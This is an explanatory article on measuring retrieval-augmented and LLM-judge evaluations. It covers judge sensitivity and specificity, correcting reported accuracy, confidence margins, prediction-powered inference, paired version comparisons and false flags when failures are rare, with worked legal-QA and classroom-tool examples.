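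The judge adds errors of its own. Rehman and colleagues had two people repeat GPT-4o-mini's judgments on 90 questions about three documents. On faithfulness, the judge agreed with them on 90% to 93% of the statements. But nearly all the statements were supported, and kappa between the judge and the people was only −0.01 to 0.30, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 between the two people. The judge seldom flagged the unsupported statements that the people flagged, which are the ones a developer needs to find.

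*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) compared several toolkits' scores with human ratings. Answer scores computed without a reference correlated only weakly with the ratings, while those from the RAGChecker toolkit correlated very strongly. A team without reference answers can still use faithfulness scores to find invented claims, but they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

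### When to use component scores

Component scores help locate a fault, and they also take little computation to repeat. Once a team has relevance labels, a program can score a new retriever on thousands of questions without generating any answers. An end-to-end test needs a new answer and a new grade for every question, and an agent like GPT-5 runs more than 20 searches for each answer. Even eRAG, which does generate answers, needs less computation than running the whole application, because processing one long prompt takes more computation than processing its passages separately.

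The labels take a long time to produce. Checking the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus took more than 400 hours for 1,005 candidate questions, or about 24 minutes each. The labels also go out of date when the documents change.

Fixed targets for retrieval scores are of limited use. Commey suggests a recall at 5 of about 0.8 as a starting point, but warns that it isn't a universal threshold. GPT-5 answered 70% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with a retriever whose recall at 5 was 0.145. On simpler questions, an application could reach the target and still misread half of what it retrieves.

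A team should use end-to-end scores to decide which version to release, because they include the effects of distraction, misreading, repeated searches and abstention. Retrieval scores are good enough to eliminate the worst of ten candidate retrievers, and the team can then test the best two or three end to end. It should also read the answers to every question that only the old or only the new retriever covers.

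An end-to-end score is easier to interpret alongside two more runs, one in which the application gets no documents and one in which someone supplies the right passages by hand. If the help assistant scores 30% with no documents, 72% normally and 88% with the right passages, better retrieval can add about 16 points. The remaining 12 points depend on how the model uses the passages, or on mistakes in the references and the grading.

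## A legal question-answering test: correcting the grader's score with human labels

If people grade some of the answers the judge graded, a team can measure the judge's mistakes and correct the score. *Beyond Case Law*, a test built on South Korea's fire-safety laws, provides the figures for a worked example. Its 876 open-ended questions come from a government petition portal, where National Fire Agency officers answered them. One question is whether an open-air corridor counts toward the floor area used to decide if a floor is "windowless" and so needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree uses the definition of floor area in a building decree, so a good answer has to draw on both decrees.

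GPT-4o judged whether each answer was factually correct and complete enough compared with the officers' reply. Two of the researchers also marked GPT-4o's own answers, with access to the official reply and the relevant laws. They agreed at a kappa of 0.88.

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
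| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge's sensitivity is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and its specificity is 27.1/28.0, or 0.968. It agrees with people on 88.3% of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.621 + 0.28 × 0.379 = 0.553, so kappa is about 0.74. That would usually count as good agreement, but the judge's score is ten points too low because nearly all its errors are false rejections, with few false acceptances to offset them.

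### Working back to the true accuracy

Rearranging the formula that gave the trivia judges' scores from a system's true accuracy yields the correction:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{reported} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. For the answers in the table, it simply returns the 72.0% that people had already found. It becomes useful for answers that only the judge has marked. *Beyond Case Law* reports the judge's scores for GPT-4o with three kinds of access to the law, and the right-hand column applies the correction to them:

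| Documents given to GPT-4o | Judge's score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 26% |
| Five found by a retriever | 44.0% | 50% |
| The right ones | 59.0% | 68% |

The correction grows with accuracy because a better system produces more correct answers that the judge can wrongly reject. The strict judge therefore understated the gain possible from better retrieval as 15 points instead of 18. At a true accuracy of about 18%, the correct answers it rejected and the wrong answers it accepted would cancel out, and below that its score would be too high.

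Now suppose the judge reports 70% for a second system. The corrected accuracy is (0.70 + 0.968 − 1)/0.818, or about 82%.

This result depends on three assumptions. The judge must do better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The human labels must be right, since the formula can only recover the score those people would have given. Most importantly, the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The share of correct answers may differ between the two sets, so a team can in principle measure the two rates once and reuse them.

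A very high score can disprove the last assumption by itself. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the judge would accept only 85% of a perfect system's answers. If it accepts 90% of another system's answers on a large test set, the formula gives an impossible 106%, so the judge must be more lenient with that system than it was with the first.

### When the judge treats two systems differently

Besides under-specified answers, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* wrongly rejected some that gave more detail than a short official reply. Both errors depend on how a system writes. If the second system writes answers of about the same length as the official ones, the judge may reject far fewer of its correct answers. Here is what the reported 70% would mean at different sensitivities, with specificity unchanged:

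| Sensitivity on the second system | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% |
| 0.85 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 73% |

In the last row, the second system is only one point better than the first. Nearly all of the rise in the judge's score from 62% to 70% would come from a change in writing style.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing one set of rates can even reverse a comparison. When two systems share the same rates, the constants in the formula cancel:

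$$\text{corrected difference} = \frac{\text{reported difference}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so dividing by a poor judge's index magnifies any error in the reported difference. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large, the judge, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The judge's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the reported difference by 0.38 put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using the judge's separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

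The legal judge's index is 0.82, so the correction would magnify an error by a factor of only 1.2. But Fiedler also found a problem with the shared correction in mathematics, where the judge's index was more similar for the two models. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the judge scored Gemma 4.6 points lower, and the shared correction widened the gap to 8.9 points.

Checking whether a judge's rates have changed takes many human marks. If people mark 100 of the second system's answers and find 72 correct, the margin of error on the judge's sensitivity is about 8 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish 0.85 from 0.90, a difference that changes the accuracy estimate by five points, as the table above shows.

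### How wide the margin is

Even a perfect grader leaves sampling error, because different questions would have given a somewhat different score. For a system that answers 72% of 200 questions correctly, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200}} \approx 0.062$$

or about 6 points either way. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

A corrected score has two more sources of error, since sensitivity and specificity also come from samples. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* combines all three. Let *p* be the reported score on *n* answers and *θ* the corrected accuracy. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the sensitivity, measured on *m*<sub>1</sub> answers that people marked correct, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the specificity, measured on *m*<sub>0</sub> answers that they marked wrong. The variance is then

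$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}}{(q_1 + q_0 - 1)^2}$$

and the margin is 1.96 times its square root. (The paper also adjusts the rates slightly for small samples.)

*Beyond Case Law* doesn't report how many answers people marked, so suppose it was 200, of which 144 were correct, and that the second system's 70% comes from 1,000 judged answers. The three terms in the numerator are then 0.00021, 0.00059 and 0.00002, and the corrected accuracy is 82%, give or take 7 points. About three quarters of that uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the human sample, so judging a million more answers would only reduce the margin to 6 points. A team that ignored the judge's errors would report 70%, give or take 3 points, a narrower range that is well below 82%.

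Sensitivity contributes the largest term here, so more human marks on correct answers would help most. The paper suggests starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using them to decide how to divide the rest. However, a team should not use the judge's verdicts to find correct or wrong answers for people to mark. If people mostly mark answers that the judge rejected, the judge's sensitivity will look much too low.

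Human marks alone sometimes give a more precise score than the judge's score corrected with those marks. The paper compares the two options for the same number of human marks, assuming that the judge can mark unlimited answers. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise, and at that level it is more precise only for a system that is right about half the time. If both are 90%, the corrected score is more precise when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%, so human marks alone would be better for an application that answers 90% of questions correctly.

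Many judges fail this test on difficult tasks. The paper tried seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Human marks alone were more precise than all seven. GPT-4.1-mini passed on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark. Marking against a clear reference is usually easier than predicting which answer people will prefer, so a help assistant's judge has a better chance of passing.

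### Using the human marks twice

The correction formula uses human marks only to learn the judge's error rates. But the same marks also show directly how many answers in the sample are correct. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It starts with the human score on the sample and adjusts it if the judge finds the other answers better or worse than the sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{others}} - \text{judge}_{\text{sample}})$$

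Suppose people accept 72% of 200 answers, while the judge accepts 62% of those 200 and 65% of 5,000 others. The sample seems to have been slightly harder than the rest. With *λ* = 1, the estimate rises by the three-point gap between the judge's two scores, to 75%. A refinement called power tuning chooses the *λ* with the smallest expected error. For the legal judge this is about 0.7, which makes the estimate 74%. If the judge is useless, *λ* falls to zero and only the human score remains. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) points out that without this tuning, a poor judge can make the margin of error wider than it would be with human labels alone.

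The next table compares the methods for a system that is right 72% of the time, with 200 human marks and a judge as good as the one in the legal test. The margins are in percentage points either way.

| Method | 1,000 other answers judged | Unlimited answers judged |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Correction formula | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 4.5 | 4.1 |

With 1,000 judged answers, the correction formula does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, and it needs about 1,400 to do equally well. Prediction-powered inference with 200 human marks does as well as about 380 human marks alone would.

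The gain depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between the two sets of marks is at least 0.4, and dropping it if that figure is below 0.2. The legal judge's squared correlation is 0.57. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human marks to calculate anything. In *The RAT* (2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted so many wrong answers to HotpotQA questions that its marks added little to 200 human ones.

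The main drawback is that the human marks have to come from the system under test. If a team used the first legal system's sample for the second system, with *λ* = 1, it would add the same 9.9 points to the reported 70% and get about 80%. The correction formula gives 82%, because it accounts for the judge wrongly rejecting more answers when more of them are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers the correction formula for this reason. That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change between systems, as they did in Fiedler's tests. In those tests, prediction-powered inference with separate human marks for each model correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, although by 15 points instead of 5. It seems wiser to mark some of each system's own answers than to rely on an old sample.

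*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constrained method for teams with few human marks. It estimates the true failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the combination that best explains all the marks while keeping the error rates within plausible limits. For example, if people have marked 20 answers wrong and the judge rejected 18 of them, the method limits the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers to between 78% and 94%. This makes the estimate steadier but adds a small bias. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same benefit as having 10% more human marks. Dividing the answers by the judge's confidence and treating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human marks were scarce.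 With plenty of marks, the bias could outweigh the benefit if the limits were wrong. The paper's mathematical analysis covers only fixed error rates, not the ranges used in practice.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Two versions of the help assistant should answer the same questions, because a hard question then lowers both scores and does little to the difference. Suppose people mark both versions on 200 questions:

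| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 138 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 38 |

The old version scores 72% and the new one 78%. If each version had answered a different set of 200 questions, the margin on the difference would be 8.5 points, so the six-point improvement could easily be due to chance. When both answer the same questions, the difference depends only on the 24 questions where their results differ. The margin falls to 4.7 points, and the improvement is probably between 1 and 11 points.

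This calculation uses human marks. With a judge's marks, pairing the questions cancels some shared errors, such as rejecting the same correct answer from both versions, but it doesn't remove any bias toward one version's style. Arawjo warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias looks statistically significant. In one of Arawjo's examples, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant difference where there was none.

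### Looking for rare failures in use

Once the help assistant is in use, the team also wants to find individual bad answers among thousands of good ones. A judge that works well on a test set can be nearly useless for this. The legal judge rejects 97% of wrong answers and 15% of correct ones. This is what would happen if it marked 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are real |
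|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2,800 | 2,710 | 1,080 | 72% |
| 1% | 100 | 97 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 1,499 | 0.6% |

The judge is equally good in every row. As wrong answers become rare, it has fewer to catch, but the number of correct answers it could flag stays at nearly 10,000. In the last row, even a judge that flagged far fewer correct answers, only 1%, would produce about ten false flags for every real one.

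MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, ran into this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, a mishandled student crisis or an answer that stops halfway. Staff read the flagged answers and decide whether the product needs to change. When a second model reviewed 140,000 flags raised over six months, it failed to confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge also cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could conclude that the answers had not become worse.

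The team made three changes. Most judges now grade each answer three to five times and flag it only if it fails every time. The team chose the model for each judge separately. It also rewrote many of the judges' instructions so that they fail an answer only for a clear and serious problem, not for a single item on a checklist.

On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Only 24 (0.6%) of the original flags were real, compared with 43 (49%) of the new ones. To check that the judges had not become too lenient, the team wrote 570 examples of egregious failures. The new judges caught all of them, while some of the old ones had missed up to a quarter of theirs.

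The drop in false flags is large enough to be convincing, but the exact figures are less convincing. Rohlfs and colleagues chose their settings using the same 2,482 cases, so new cases would probably produce a worse result. They also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. Thirty of the 43 real flags were for malformed or cut-off answers, which are easier to recognise than false claims. They tested the three changes together, so it is unknown how much each one helped.

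The 570 egregious cases were deliberately obvious, and some judges were tested on as few as 12. A judge that catches 12 out of 12 could still miss a quarter of such failures. The result also doesn't measure how well the judges catch moderate failures, which the new rules are more likely to miss. If the runs were independent, a good answer that fails one run in five would fail all five runs 0.03% of the time, but a bad answer that fails nine runs in ten would go unflagged 41% of the time. MagicSchool puts these split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority list. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable because a separate system handles urgent cases in real time, and they advise against using the unanimous rule for those cases.

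Flags are also a poor way to measure how often the assistant fails. When failures are rare, the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on knowing the judge's false-rejection rate. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong and the legal judge now rejects 14% of correct answers instead of 15%. If the team still assumes 15%, the correction formula gives a failure rate slightly below zero. Shen and colleagues show that at this failure rate, an error in the assumed false-rejection rate distorts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed share of wrong answers caught.

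To learn how many failures the judge misses, a person has to read a random sample of answers, including ones the judge did not flag. If 300 random answers contain no failures, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 random answers with no failures.
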